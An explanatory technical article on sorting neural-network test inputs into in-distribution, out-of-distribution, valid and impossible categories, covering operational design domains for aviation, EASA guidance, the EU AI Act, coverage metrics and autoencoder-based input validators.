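# Categories of input data for testing neural networks: in-distribution, out-of-distribution, realistic and unrealistic inputs

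## Why test inputs are sorted into categories

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters. Training adjusts these parameters until the function's outputs mostly match the right answers for a set of examples, such as photographs labeled with the things they show. The trained network then returns an answer for any input of the right size. A photograph classifier, for example, assigns a class to every grid of numbers with the right dimensions, including grids that show nothing its builders had in mind. A tester therefore has to consider the input when deciding what a wrong answer means.

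For that reason, testers distinguish between inputs that resemble the training data (in-distribution inputs), inputs that differ from it but can still occur (out-of-distribution, or OOD, inputs), and inputs that cannot occur at all. The practical reason, according to *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026), is that networks that perform well on in-distribution data misbehave severely on OOD inputs, which are very likely to occur in use. In *Cats are not fish* (2020), Berend, Xie and colleagues made an early call for testers to take account of the training data. They reported that taking account of it in both testing and the retraining that follows outperformed retraining that ignored it by up to 21.5%.

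### Valid and invalid inputs in conventional software

A function that computes the square root of a real number requires that the number not be negative. Such a requirement on the input is called a precondition. The usual implementation checks the sign first and raises an error for −4, so the arithmetic never runs on it. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, use a square-root function to explain validity in conventional programs, where an input is valid if it satisfies the preconditions. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, give pseudocode for the general pattern, in which the program runs its functional logic if the input is valid and an error routine otherwise. Because valid and invalid inputs reach different code, a tester can test the arithmetic and the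 error handling separately, and a failure in either group of tests points to a specific part of the program.

Input space partitioning turns this into a method. As Ammann and Offutt's textbook chapter *Input Space Partitioning* sets it out, the tester divides the domain D of possible inputs into blocks b₁, …, bₙ that do not overlap and that together cover everything:

bᵢ ∩ bⱼ = ∅ for i ≠ j, and b₁ ∪ b₂ ∪ … ∪ bₙ = D.

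The tester then picks values from each block. The chapter's running example is a program that takes three whole numbers as the sides of a triangle and names the type of triangle. Its blocks are scalene, such as (4, 5, 6); isosceles but not equilateral, such as (3, 3, 4); equilateral, such as (3, 3, 3); and invalid, such as (3, 4, 8), where the sides of 3 and 4 are too short to form a triangle with a side of 8. The isosceles block excludes equilateral triangles because they are also isosceles and would otherwise belong to two blocks. The chapter advises testers to include at least one group of valid values and one of invalid values, and allows them to model the two groups separately and cover the invalid one less thoroughly.

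This approach assumes that any test in a block is as good as any other. The structure of the triangle program's code gives the tester good reason to believe this. The inputs (3, 3, 3) and (7, 7, 7) pass the same comparisons and run the same statements, so a program that handles one correctly will almost certainly handle the other. Very large sides might still overflow the computer's integers, and the chapter recommends extra tests near boundaries because values there often cause trouble.

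Testers can also use the error to find the edge of the valid region. Marculescu and Feldt (2018), in *Finding a boundary between valid and invalid regions of the input space*, tested a program that converts text into calendar dates and throws an error when it fails. They counted an input as valid if the program processed it without an error. Starting from valid dates, they changed digits until the error appeared, then kept changing them until it disappeared. This gave them matched sets of strings on either side of the boundary, even though the valid dates do not form one connected region (January 31 is valid, January 32 is not, and February 1 is valid again).

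### What changes with a network

A network has no error branch for such a search to find. The same layers process every input, and Dola and colleagues note that the possible outputs usually include none for "error". Riccio and Tonella give the example of an animal classifier that returns the name of an animal even when shown a car. The network's confidence, the score it attaches to the answer it returns, doesn't reliably reveal the problem either. In *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023), an ordinary digit classifier given images of random noise assigned some of them to a digit with a confidence above 0.9.

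Valid and invalid inputs also activate many of the same units in a network. Dola and colleagues measured neuron coverage, the share of a network's units whose output exceeds a threshold, which testers had adopted as a counterpart to the share of code that a test suite runs. On a small digit classifier with 52 such units, the first 100 valid tests from one generator activated 24 units and the first 100 invalid ones activated 23. With another generator, adding the invalid tests raised coverage from 36 units to 42. In conventional software, the extra coverage from invalid inputs is in the checking and error-handling code, which those inputs are meant to test. Neuron coverage counts all activated units in the same total, so a tester can reach high coverage with inputs that are irrelevant to the task. Across the generators in the study, an average of 42% of the tests were invalid by the study's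 measure.

The assumption that a network treats all inputs in a class alike can also fail. *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement* (Cheng and Yan, 2021) considers a network that detects vehicles ahead of a car. Experts might place all images of straight roads in sunny weather in one class, because they expect the network to detect the vehicle in every one of them. The network might then miss a white vehicle in a sunny image with snow on the road. Cheng and Yan therefore call the equivalence *believed*. It means only that, among the tests run so far, any two with the same category values received the same verdict. When a new test breaks the pattern, engineers can change the network so that it passes, or they can split the class, for instance by adding snow as a category. Either way, this definition doesn't let engineers infer from a tested member of a class how the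 network will handle the untested ones, which was the appeal of partitioning.

We can expect such surprises because a network has no equivalent of the shared path through the code that linked (3, 3, 3) with (7, 7, 7). In *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023) describe how small, carefully chosen changes to an ordinary input lead to wrong predictions, and observe that a failing input has many failing neighbours. A class that looks uniform to an expert can therefore contain clusters of failing inputs. Finer classes help but require more tests. Cheng and Yan calculate that covering every combination of 50 categories with two values each takes at least 2⁵⁰ tests, or about 10¹⁵. Covering every *pair* of values takes at most 4,900 tests, but doesn't guarantee coverage of three conditions acting together, such as the white vehicle on a snowy road in sunshine.

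The missing precondition is hard to write by hand as a check on inputs before they reach the network. *RBT4DNN* (2025), which tests networks against written requirements, avoids stating preconditions over raw inputs because the input space is sparse, high-dimensional and uninterpretable. For example, nobody has a formula over pixel values that is true exactly when a picture shows a handwritten digit, and a program that could check this would already do most of what a digit recogniser does.

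The standard digit data set gives an idea of the scale. MNIST consists of 70,000 grey-scale images of handwritten digits, and developers normally train on 60,000 of them. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and each pixel takes one of 256 levels, from 0 to 255. The number of possible images is

256⁷⁸⁴ = 10^(784 × log₁₀ 256) ≈ 10¹⁸⁸⁸.

Changing one pixel in one training image can produce 784 × 255 = 199,920 different images, more than three times the number in the whole training set. Nearly all of the 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images look like static. Riccio and Tonella describe the images that are meaningful for the task as a tiny portion of the space, and a tester who drew images at random would in practice never find one.

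### The terms

The *input space* is every input the network can accept. For the digit classifier, that is all 10¹⁸⁸⁸ images. The *intended domain* is the set of inputs and conditions that the network's makers say it should handle. Engineers of aircraft and road vehicles specify it as parameters with permitted ranges, such as rainfall or wind speed, and call it an *operational design domain*, or ODD.

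The *training distribution* is the probability distribution from which the training examples are assumed to have come. An input is *in-distribution* if it could plausibly have come from there too. Definitions of *out-of-distribution* (OOD) inputs vary. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines them as all inputs that are not in-distribution, which groups a photograph taken in fog with pure static. The three-way division uses OOD only for inputs that can occur and calls the rest *impossible inputs*. The network accepts impossible inputs, but under stated assumptions the process that feeds it cannot produce them, even through a fault or an attack. The assumptions matter because an attacker who can write directly to the network's input makes every image possible.

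Some authors apply these terms to whole data sets. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), test data are OOD when the joint distribution of inputs and answers differs from that of the training data. A test set containing only images of the digit 5 meets this condition, even though each image could have come from the training distribution. The three-way division sorts individual inputs, so a tester has to check which sense of OOD a result relies on.

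Riccio and Tonella define a *valid input* as one that a competent person can confidently assign an answer from the task's set of answers. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, uses a somewhat stricter definition: the input should belong to the input domain, the software should be able to execute it, and people should find it meaningful. A network can execute any input of the right size, so validity depends mostly on human judgement. A *realistic input* resembles what the model would receive in use. A valid input need not be realistic. In Riccio and Tonella's example, a heavily edited picture of a dog may look extremely unrealistic and still be recognisable as an animal. Realism also comes in degrees, while an input is either possible or impossible under given assumptions.

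Differences between the training data and the inputs met in use fall under two headings. In *covariate shift* the inputs look different while the right answers stay the same. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) states this with P(x) for the distribution of inputs x and P(y | x) for the distribution of answers y given an input:

P_train(x) ≠ P_test(x), while P_train(y | x) = P_test(y | x).

A vision model trained on daytime images faces *covariate shift* when it is used at night. *Semantic shift* occurs when an input shows something outside the task's set of answers. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes, and an input can shift along both, as when a network trained only on cars in daylight is given a bicycle at night. Testers need to distinguish them because the model should still find the right answer under covariate shift but, as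 Yang, Zhou and colleagues explain in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), should make no prediction under semantic shift. For example, a food classifier should reject a selfie rather than assign it to a dish.

The intended domain is not the same as the training distribution. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) draw the operational design domain and the region the model has learned as distinct areas within everything the system could meet. For a traffic-sign detector built for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the domain. A rare European sign is inside it, but the model may not have learned the sign from only a handful of training images. In that case, the sign is out-of-distribution for the model, but the makers are still responsible for it.

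A *test oracle* is the source of the correct answers that testers check outputs against. A *validator* is a program that accepts or rejects test inputs, usually by comparing them with the training data. An *operational profile* records how often each kind of input occurs in use.

### Seven inputs to a digit reader

Sorting an input means deciding whether it lies in the intended domain, resembles the training data, can arise, and has a correct answer. Suppose a network trained on MNIST reads digits from paper slips under a fixed camera. Software shrinks each frame to 28 × 28 pixels by averaging and inverts it, so white paper turns black and dark ink turns bright, as in MNIST. The makers declare that the system handles single handwritten digits on paper of any shade, with a working camera. The camera may fail, but the software works as designed and nobody can tamper with it.

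| Input | In the intended domain? | Like the training data? | Able to arise? | Has a correct answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, 5 |
| A 5 on a grey background | Yes | No, MNIST backgrounds are black | Yes, from grey paper | Yes, 5 |
| A shape between 4 and 9 | Yes | Largely | Yes | None that readers can give with confidence |
| A letter B | No | No | Yes, somebody writes one | None among the ten digits |
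| A picture of a shirt | No | No | Yes, if somebody puts one under the camera | None among the ten digits |
| A blank frame from a dead camera | No | No | Yes, through a fault | None |
| Random pixels | No | No | No | None |

The 5 on grey paper fails only the comparison with the training data. Two of the generators that Riccio and Tonella studied altered the pixels of a 5 and often left it on a background that was not completely black. Validators rejected many images in which people could still read a digit. The 42% that Dola and colleagues reported needs the same caution, because they also counted inputs as invalid for being unlike the training data. A tester who discards every input unlike the training data will not find out that the reader fails on grey paper, which its makers promised it could handle.

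The disagreement is reversed for the shape between 4 and 9. It is familiar handwriting on an ordinary slip, but readers cannot confidently say which digit it is, so it is not a valid input by Riccio and Tonella's definition. The writer presumably meant one of the two digits. If the tester uses the intended digit as the oracle, the network can fail by giving an answer that many people would have given.

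The letter, the shirt and the blank frame receive the same four verdicts, but a tester would treat them differently. People will write letters in a box meant for digits quite often, whereas a shirt may not appear under the camera for years, and only the operational profile records that difference. The letter and the shirt are cases of semantic shift and should be rejected, while a blank frame means that somebody should repair the camera. Hodge and colleagues list faulty sensors, such as cameras that produce blurred images, among the causes of covariate shift. A slightly blurred 5 is an example because it is still a 5, but the blank frame is not, because the slip under the dead camera may well have a 5 on it that the image no longer shows.

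An image of random pixels counts as impossible because of the equipment that supplies the network's inputs. If a camera's 2,800 × 2,800 readings are reduced to a 28 × 28 image, each pixel is an average of 10,000 readings. A broken sensor that emits pure static would then produce an almost even grey, with pixels rarely more than about three levels from the middle of the scale, and could not produce static at 28 × 28. But if another program can send images straight to the network, static becomes a possible input. A tester can also construct such an image and feed it to the network, which will label it as a digit. Some inputs to conventional software are impossible in a stricter sense, because no tester could construct them. *Input Space Partitioning* mentions a one-element list in which an element occurs more than once.

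Sorting test inputs into categories supports two kinds of testing. *Functional testing* checks that the model does its task correctly on inputs in its intended domain. *Robustness testing* checks that it behaves acceptably when inputs are disturbed, unfamiliar or invalid, although authors disagree on how much of this the word "robustness" should cover. The categories also matter within robustness testing, where *TestifAI* (2026) separates failures under plausible disturbances from failures on invalid or highly unrealistic inputs. The boundary between functional and robustness testing depends on what the makers have declared. Misreading a 5 on grey paper is a functional failure if they promised that the model would read digits on paper of any shade, but a robustness issue if they promised only white paper.

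## Describing the intended domain by its parameters

A tester can check a promise about how a digit reader handles grey paper only if the promise is precise. An operational design domain (ODD) is meant to provide that precision by specifying the conditions in which a system is designed to operate. The automotive industry developed the idea for self-driving vehicles, whose operating conditions include geography, weather and time of day. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) develops a version for aircraft systems that contain trained models.

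In their account, each parameter has a range of permitted values and, where relevant, a distribution of how often those values occur over a period. The parameters typically fall into three groups. Environmental parameters describe the world outside the product, such as air temperature, wind and dust, or brightness for a system with a camera. Operational parameters describe the product itself, such as altitude, speed and pitch angle. System health parameters specify whether the system must keep working after a sensor fails or a control surface is damaged. In the digit reader's declaration, "a working camera" is a health parameter, so the blank frame from a dead camera lay outside the domain.

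With n parameters, the ranges together form a box in n dimensions, and the domain D lies inside it:

D ⊆ [a₁, b₁] × [a₂, b₂] × … × [aₙ, bₙ].

The domain is often smaller than the box, because the permitted range of one parameter can depend on the value of another. For example, the acceptable landing speed of an aircraft depends on the weather.

Engineers first describe the domain of the whole product, then assign each subsystem the part in which it has to work. They do the same for each machine-learning component within a subsystem and for the model inside that component. The component consists of the model and the ordinary software around it, which prepares the inputs and processes the outputs. A model's domain is usually the same as its component's or smaller, though engineers sometimes make a domain larger than the product requires to leave a margin.

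### A take-off example

Kaakai and colleagues illustrate this with a flight envelope, the combinations of altitude and speed at which an aircraft may fly. They give speed as a Mach number, the ratio of the aircraft's true airspeed to the local speed of sound. One component handles take-off, and its specified ranges are

0 ≤ Mach ≤ 0.4 and −1,300 ft ≤ altitude ≤ 15,000 ft.

The example has too little take-off data from negative altitudes (those below sea level) to train a model, so the engineers restrict the model to 0 ft and above. The component still has to handle the remaining 1,300 ft, for instance by passing those take-offs to conventional software. The lack of training data has therefore narrowed the model's domain but not the component's.

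An input is *nominal* if it lies in the interior of the domain and is correct with respect to the requirements. *Edge cases* and *corner cases* lie at the domain's limits. A corner case is *feasible* if it belongs to the intended function and *infeasible* if it does not. *Outliers* lie outside the domain and include the infeasible corner cases. These labels are relative to a particular domain, so the same input can have one label for the component and another for the model.

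| Mach | Altitude | For the component | For the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 ft | Nominal | Edge case |
| 0 | 0 ft | Edge case | Feasible corner case |
| 0.4 | −1,300 ft | Feasible corner case | Outlier |
| 0 | 15,000 ft | Infeasible corner case | Infeasible corner case |
| 0.5 | 5,000 ft | Outlier | Outlier |

The first input is at the model's lowest altitude but well inside the component's range. The second is at the model's lowest altitude and speed, but only its speed is at the component's limit. The third is a take-off that the component must handle but the model must never receive. The fourth would require an aircraft to stand still on a runway at 15,000 ft, and no airport has a runway that high. Each of the fourth input's values is within its range, so a check on the ranges alone would accept it.

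The written definitions do not quite match this table. Kaakai and colleagues define an edge case as a point where *exactly one* parameter has an extreme value, and a corner case as a point where *at least one* does. Taken literally, these definitions make every edge case a corner case too, although Kaakai and colleagues describe the categories as disjoint. They call (0.1, 0) an edge case and (0, 0) a corner case, so a corner case needs two or more parameters at their limits.

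Even this reading works only for box-shaped domains. If the permitted speed rises with altitude, for example, one side of the domain slopes. A point halfway along that side is on the boundary, even though neither speed nor altitude is at its overall minimum or maximum. The paper also describes feasible corner cases as the vertices of the domain, and a tester with an irregular domain would do better to use that description than to count extreme values.

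The last row of the table shows how a domain can be wrong. Heavy aircraft such as cargo planes often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. If the makers never meant to include them, Mach 0.5 is outside the domain and the specification is correct. If they did, a requirement is missing, and this will become apparent on the first cargo flights. Kaakai and colleagues distinguish the *as-specified* domain from the *as-operated* one, which in this case extends to Mach 0.5. A take-off at Mach 0.5 and 5,000 ft is an outlier for the component under the as-specified domain but an edge case under the as-operated one.

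### Errors that look normal

Two further categories cover inputs that are inside the stated ranges but should not be there. One is the *inlier*, which in this vocabulary results from a data error. For example, a scaling mistake could turn a true altitude of 20,000 ft into 2,000 ft, changing the input from (0.35, 20,000) to (0.35, 2,000). A range check would catch the original input as an outlier but would miss the altered one, which looks like an ordinary take-off.

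A *novelty* is an input that lies inside the domain only because the engineers left out a parameter. For example, the speed of sound rises with air temperature, so an aircraft at a given airspeed has a lower Mach number in warmer air. If the training data came from cooler conditions and temperature is not a parameter, the model may receive a familiar pair of numbers in a situation where its learned response is wrong. In the paper's example, an input of (0.3, 14,000) produces a response suited to (0.225, 14,000). The size of this gap can only be illustrative, because the speed of sound grows with the square root of absolute temperature, and warming alone would have to raise that temperature by almost 80% to lower Mach 0.3 to 0.225 at constant airspeed.

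Conversely, an input can look like an outlier because the engineers left out a parameter that would have made it nominal. Whether an input is a novelty or this kind of false outlier depends on both the input and how well the engineers described the domain.

### Effects and remedies

Kaakai and colleagues use the categories to work out what could go wrong with each type of input and what engineers could do about it. They also divide nominal inputs into those used to train the model and those that were not.

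| Category | Possible effect | Examples of remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal, seen in training | Poor performance on particular known inputs | Detect those inputs, replace their values or switch to a fallback |
| Nominal, new | Poor performance in some regions of the domain | Identify the regions, watch for drift in the data, use another function there |
| Edge case or feasible corner case | Malfunction of the model | Monitor for extreme values, keep the aircraft within its flight limits |
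| Outlier | Malfunction if the input reaches the model | Filter the input out, flag the fault, use another function, check whether the domain is wrong |
| Inlier | Incorrect response | Compare readings from independent, dissimilar sources |
| Novelty | Incorrect response | Search for missing parameters during development, check that outputs stay within range |

When an input is outside the model's domain but inside the component's, the component must receive it and keep it from the model. When the input is also outside the component's domain, the surrounding subsystem must do this instead. Submitting a take-off at (0.4, −1,300) to the complete component therefore tests whether the filter and the fallback work. The model's potential answer is irrelevant, provided the input never reaches the model.

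Novelties are the hardest to deal with, because a monitor could recognise them during operation only if the developers already knew the relevant feature, in which case they could have made it a parameter. Output checks help only when the wrong response falls outside the permitted range. Developers therefore have to address novelties mostly earlier, while searching for parameters. They must also keep outliers, inliers and novelties out of the training data, or the model may learn responses that contradict its intended function.

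The scheme came out of an aviation standards committee, and Kaakai and colleagues say its validation depends largely on committee consensus and eventual endorsement by regulators. Practitioners were applying it to collision avoidance and to the spacing of landing aircraft, but the paper does not report how many failures the categories helped find.

### European aviation guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) lists the same data categories in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (2024). The paper sets objectives for applicants (companies seeking approval for a system) and suggests ways to meet those objectives. It covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, as long as the model does not change after approval.

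An applicant first documents the operating conditions of the whole system, including any dependencies between parameters. The applicant then defines more detailed parameters for the machine-learning component and traces them to the system's parameters where possible. Some will be new at this level. For example, a camera's domain may need limits on brightness, contrast and blur from vibration, which would not appear in a description of where an aircraft may fly. Subject-matter experts review the parameters, their ranges and their dependencies.

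EASA expects applicants to collect data in accordance with the intended domain and to set requirements for accuracy, origin, labelling, completeness and representativeness, and for the independence of the test set from the data used in development. Applicants must also specify how the system will monitor the domain and detect out-of-distribution inputs in operation. Near the end of development, they reassess the domain and confirm that the test data cover all of it. The suggested performance evaluation covers every pair of ODD parameters. Like the pairwise testing that Cheng and Yan analysed, it can miss failures that three conditions cause together.

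EASA says much less about how to determine the parameters. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) identifies this as a key remaining difficulty, because developers get only limited guidance on deriving the component's domain from assumptions about the system's operation.

Newer documents have not yet replaced Issue 02. EASA has released a Proposed Issue 03 for consultation, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more autonomous systems. EASA (2026) still called it "Proposed" in a paper prepared for a conference of civil aviation directors in September 2026. In a separate formal rulemaking process, EASA published a first proposal of detailed specifications and guidance, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Aviación al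 Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that a second was due in 2026. The industry standard to which Kaakai and colleagues were contributing, ED-324 or ARP6983, was also unfinished when its developers, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), presented the seventh draft in August 2025. They planned to limit the first issue to models that learn from labelled examples and do not adapt in use, and to leave out the most safety-critical functions.

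### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

The proposed aviation specifications respond to the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 3 of the Act defines a system's *intended purpose* as the use the provider intends for it, including the specific context and conditions of use, as described in the provider's instructions, technical documentation, and promotional or sales material. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems.

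The makers declare an intended purpose, as they do an ODD, but it need not contain parameters or ranges. It can also be wider than the domain the engineers tested. Suppose the Act's definitions applied directly to the take-off system. If the sales brochure offered the system for all aircraft, its intended purpose would include cargo flights at Mach 0.5, even though the engineers had specified 0.4. If the instructions excluded cargo aircraft and an airline installed the system in one anyway, that would be misuse, and probably foreseeable.

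The Act distinguishes between foreseeable and unforeseeable departures from the domain, which an ODD by itself does not, and this affects what providers have to examine. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to evaluate the risks that arise both when a system is used for its intended purpose and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. Some departures from an ODD are faults rather than misuse, such as a camera failing during normal use. Article 15 addresses these by requiring systems to be resilient to errors and faults.

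The definitions have applied since 2 February 2025, but most of the duties have not taken effect. The Act originally set August 2026 and August 2027 as the starting dates for high-risk systems. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

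### Measuring coverage

EASA wants test data to cover the whole domain but leaves open how to show that it does. One method in its concept paper is to divide the domain into small boxes, or hypercubes, and count the data points in each. The difficulty is that the number of boxes multiplies with every added parameter. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a way to reduce the number of boxes before counting the data points.

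Their method has five steps. Engineers combine related parameters where they can, such as the type and intensity of precipitation. They then work out which parameters depend on one another, and use those dependencies to rule out combinations that cannot occur or do not matter for safety. Only then do they divide what is left into bins, with finer bins where a parameter matters more. Finally they compute

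coverage = (required combinations with at least one data point) / (all required combinations),

and the test set is complete only when this equals 1.

The demonstration uses VerticalCAS, a collision avoidance system that advises pilots on climbing and descending. Five variables describe an encounter: the relative altitude of the other aircraft, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they are closest, and the advice that the system gave in the previous step. With 100, 32, 32, 60 and 9 bins respectively, the full grid has

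100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 combinations.

Stefani and colleagues hold the other aircraft's vertical speed constant, because that aircraft flies level in their scenarios, and merge the nine possible values of the previous advice into one. This leaves 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 combinations.

Two rules shrink the grid further. The first removes encounters in which the aircraft are too far apart in altitude to collide in the time available. A conflict means coming within 100 ft vertically, and the pilot's own aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 ft per minute, or about 53 ft per second. With τ seconds left, the largest altitude difference that still matters is

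h_max(τ) = min(1,500 ft, 100 ft + (3,200/60) × τ).

With ten seconds left, this is about 633 ft. With about 26 seconds or more left, it is the full 1,500 ft of the domain. The second rule removes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically. Together, the rules leave 76,416 combinations, about 60% fewer than without them.

The 1.97 million rows of existing simulation data covered 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations in the larger grid (3.36%) and 2,001 of the 76,416 in the smaller one (2.62%). These low figures are unsurprising because the simulations weren't designed for coverage, but they show that the size of a data set is a poor measure of its coverage. In the larger grid, each covered combination had about 300 rows on average, while more than 96% of combinations had none. The program also lists the missing combinations, which engineers can turn into new scenarios.

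The two rules removed some possible encounters as well as impossible ones. Of the 6,455 combinations in the simulation data, the rules excluded 4,454, or about 69%. Stefani and colleagues exclude aircraft that are moving apart because they consider them harmless, which assumes that neither pilot reverses direction. The first rule also assumes that the other aircraft flies level. If it could also climb or descend at 3,200 ft per minute, the full altitude range would matter from about 13 seconds rather than 26. Their claim that the reduction keeps every safety-relevant combination therefore holds only under the assumptions of their scenarios.

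Dropping two variables gives by far the largest reduction, from 55 million to 192,000. One of them, the previous advice, affects what the system recommends next, because it is there to stop the advice from switching back and forth. One test in a merged bin doesn't show how the system handles the other eight values. In any bin, a single data point counts as coverage whether the system responded well or badly. For this last reason, the paper describes coverage as necessary but not sufficient for safety.

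### Named parameters and learned features

VerticalCAS is a favourable case because its parameters are also the network's inputs, so the network cannot distinguish two encounters with the same five values. For a network that takes camera images, the parameters only summarise the input. Many images can share the same brightness, weather and time of day, and the network may respond to something in them that no parameter describes. Cheng and Yan's white vehicle on a snowy road is an example if snow is not one of the parameters.

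The main objection to describing a domain by ranges is that people choose parameters they can name and measure, whereas a network learns whatever features reduced its errors in training. Stefani and colleagues concede that covering the parameters does not guarantee covering the network's internal representation, in which clearly different inputs may be close together and similar ones far apart. EASA warns that parameters such as brightness might be "too shallow" for checking whether a set of images is representative, noting, for example, that nobody can codify all possible backgrounds. According to *Specifying Operational Design Domain in Autonomous Driving for Comprehensive Data Evaluation*, domain definitions for road vehicles are also often so ambiguous that it is hard to establish whether a data set contains the conditions they name.

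One reply is to derive the domain from data. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, start with a set of recorded operating conditions x₁, …, x_N that belong to the domain. Each record gives any new condition x a score between 0 and 1,

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ)),

which is 1 at the record itself and falls towards 0 with distance. The matrix Σᵢ sets how quickly it falls in each direction. The scores combine into

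α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)).

If two records each give a condition a score of 0.5 and the rest give it 0, the total is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The condition belongs to the domain if its total reaches a threshold. Engineers decide how often they are willing to exclude a condition wrongly, then set the threshold using records they held back. If they also have records from outside the domain, the method narrows the influence of nearby in-domain records until every outside record scores below the threshold.

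A domain derived from data captures dependencies between parameters that hand-written ranges can miss, such as the effect of weather on landing speed. It can also have gaps and curved edges, unlike a box defined by ranges. But the data include only the parameters that somebody decided to record. If nobody recorded air temperature during take-off, the derived domain will contain the same novelties as the specified one.

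For images, the check can use the pixels instead. EASA describes a general framework in which a function D takes a data set and returns the probability that it is in-distribution. This probability should be high for in-distribution data sets and low for others. Applicants can test both requirements without labelling the images with correct answers. The function may itself be a trained model, and it can respond to backgrounds that nobody thought to list.

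Comparing an input with existing data cannot establish whether the network must handle it. A check based on training data from take-offs up to Mach 0.4 would probably reject a cargo flight at Mach 0.5, whether the engineers had excluded cargo aircraft on purpose or forgotten them. A tester needs the declared domain to determine whether that rejection is correct or the training data need more cargo flights.

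## Sorting inputs with a model of the training data

To decide which images a network has to handle using a declared domain, a tester must look at each image, but test generators produce thousands of them. A test generator is a program that alters or invents inputs until the network gives a wrong answer. Some of the resulting images are too smeared for anyone to label, and a wrong answer on one of these is little evidence of how well the network does its task. To discard such images without inspecting each one, testers use a validator, usually a second model trained on the same data as the network under test. The validator scores each input by how closely it resembles the training data and accepts it if the score is on the right side of a threshold.

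### Density, distance and reconstruction

*Enhancing Valid Test Input Generation with Distribution Awareness for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2024) divides validators into three types by the score they use.

A *density* score estimates how probable an input is under the training distribution. PixelCNN++, for example, goes through an image pixel by pixel and predicts each value from the ones before it. The probabilities multiply, so their logarithms add up:

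log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

In a handwritten digit from MNIST, a pixel that follows several black rows is almost certainly black too. A bright speck there has a very low probability and reduces the score of the whole image.

A *distance* score compares features, which are the numbers a trained network computes for an image in its inner layers. A validator called DeepKNN takes the feature list z of the new input and measures how far it is from the k-th nearest training image, whose features are z_k:

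d_k = ‖z − z_k‖.

Zhang and colleagues set k to 50 for digits. If k were 1, a single odd training image could make a similarly odd input look familiar. DeepSVDD, another distance method, trains a network to map the training images into a sphere and scores an input by its distance from the centre.

A *reconstruction* score measures how well a model rebuilds an image after compressing it. The model learns only from the training images, so it tends to rebuild unfamiliar images badly. Both main studies of validators in software testing used this type of score, with a variational autoencoder (VAE) as the model.

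### How an autoencoder checks an image

A VAE consists of an *encoder*, a network that turns an image into a short list of numbers, and a *decoder*, a network that turns such a list back into an image. The space of possible lists is called the *latent space*. Developers train the two networks together so that the rebuilt training images match the originals and the lists roughly follow a standard bell-shaped distribution. Because the list is much shorter than the image, the VAE has to rebuild the image using regularities that many training images share, such as pen strokes and black backgrounds.

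In the version that Dola and colleagues used, the encoder returns a mean and a standard deviation for each number in the list. The program draws a random list from that range and passes it to the decoder, which returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every pixel. The program then calculates how probable the *original* image x would be if its pixels came from those distributions. With L random draws, the score is the average

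p(x) = (1/L) × [p(x | μ₁, σ₁) + … + p(x | μ_L, σ_L)],

which is called the reconstruction probability. The validator accepts the image if p(x) is at or above the threshold.

A change of background can dominate this score even when people can still read the digit easily. Suppose pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the VAE receives a clear 5 on a dark grey background with a value of 0.2. The VAE has learned only black backgrounds, so for each of 600 background pixels the decoder returns a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Each of these pixels is then four standard deviations from its predicted value, which lowers the logarithm of its probability by 4²/2 = 8 compared with a black pixel. Over 600 pixels the total reduction is 4,800, which outweighs any effect of the digit's shape on the score.

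### Two ways to set the threshold

Dola and colleagues set the threshold using a second data set that represents invalid inputs. Its images must have the same dimensions as the training images but show different kinds of things. For MNIST, they chose FashionMNIST, which contains small grey-scale pictures of clothing. For SVHN, a set of colour photographs of house numbers, they chose CIFAR-10, which contains pictures of animals and vehicles. Riccio and Tonella call this method DAIV, for distribution-aware input validation.

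DAIV scores both data sets, tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the highest F-measure. This combines precision, the share of rejected inputs that really are invalid, with recall, the share of invalid inputs that the validator rejects:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

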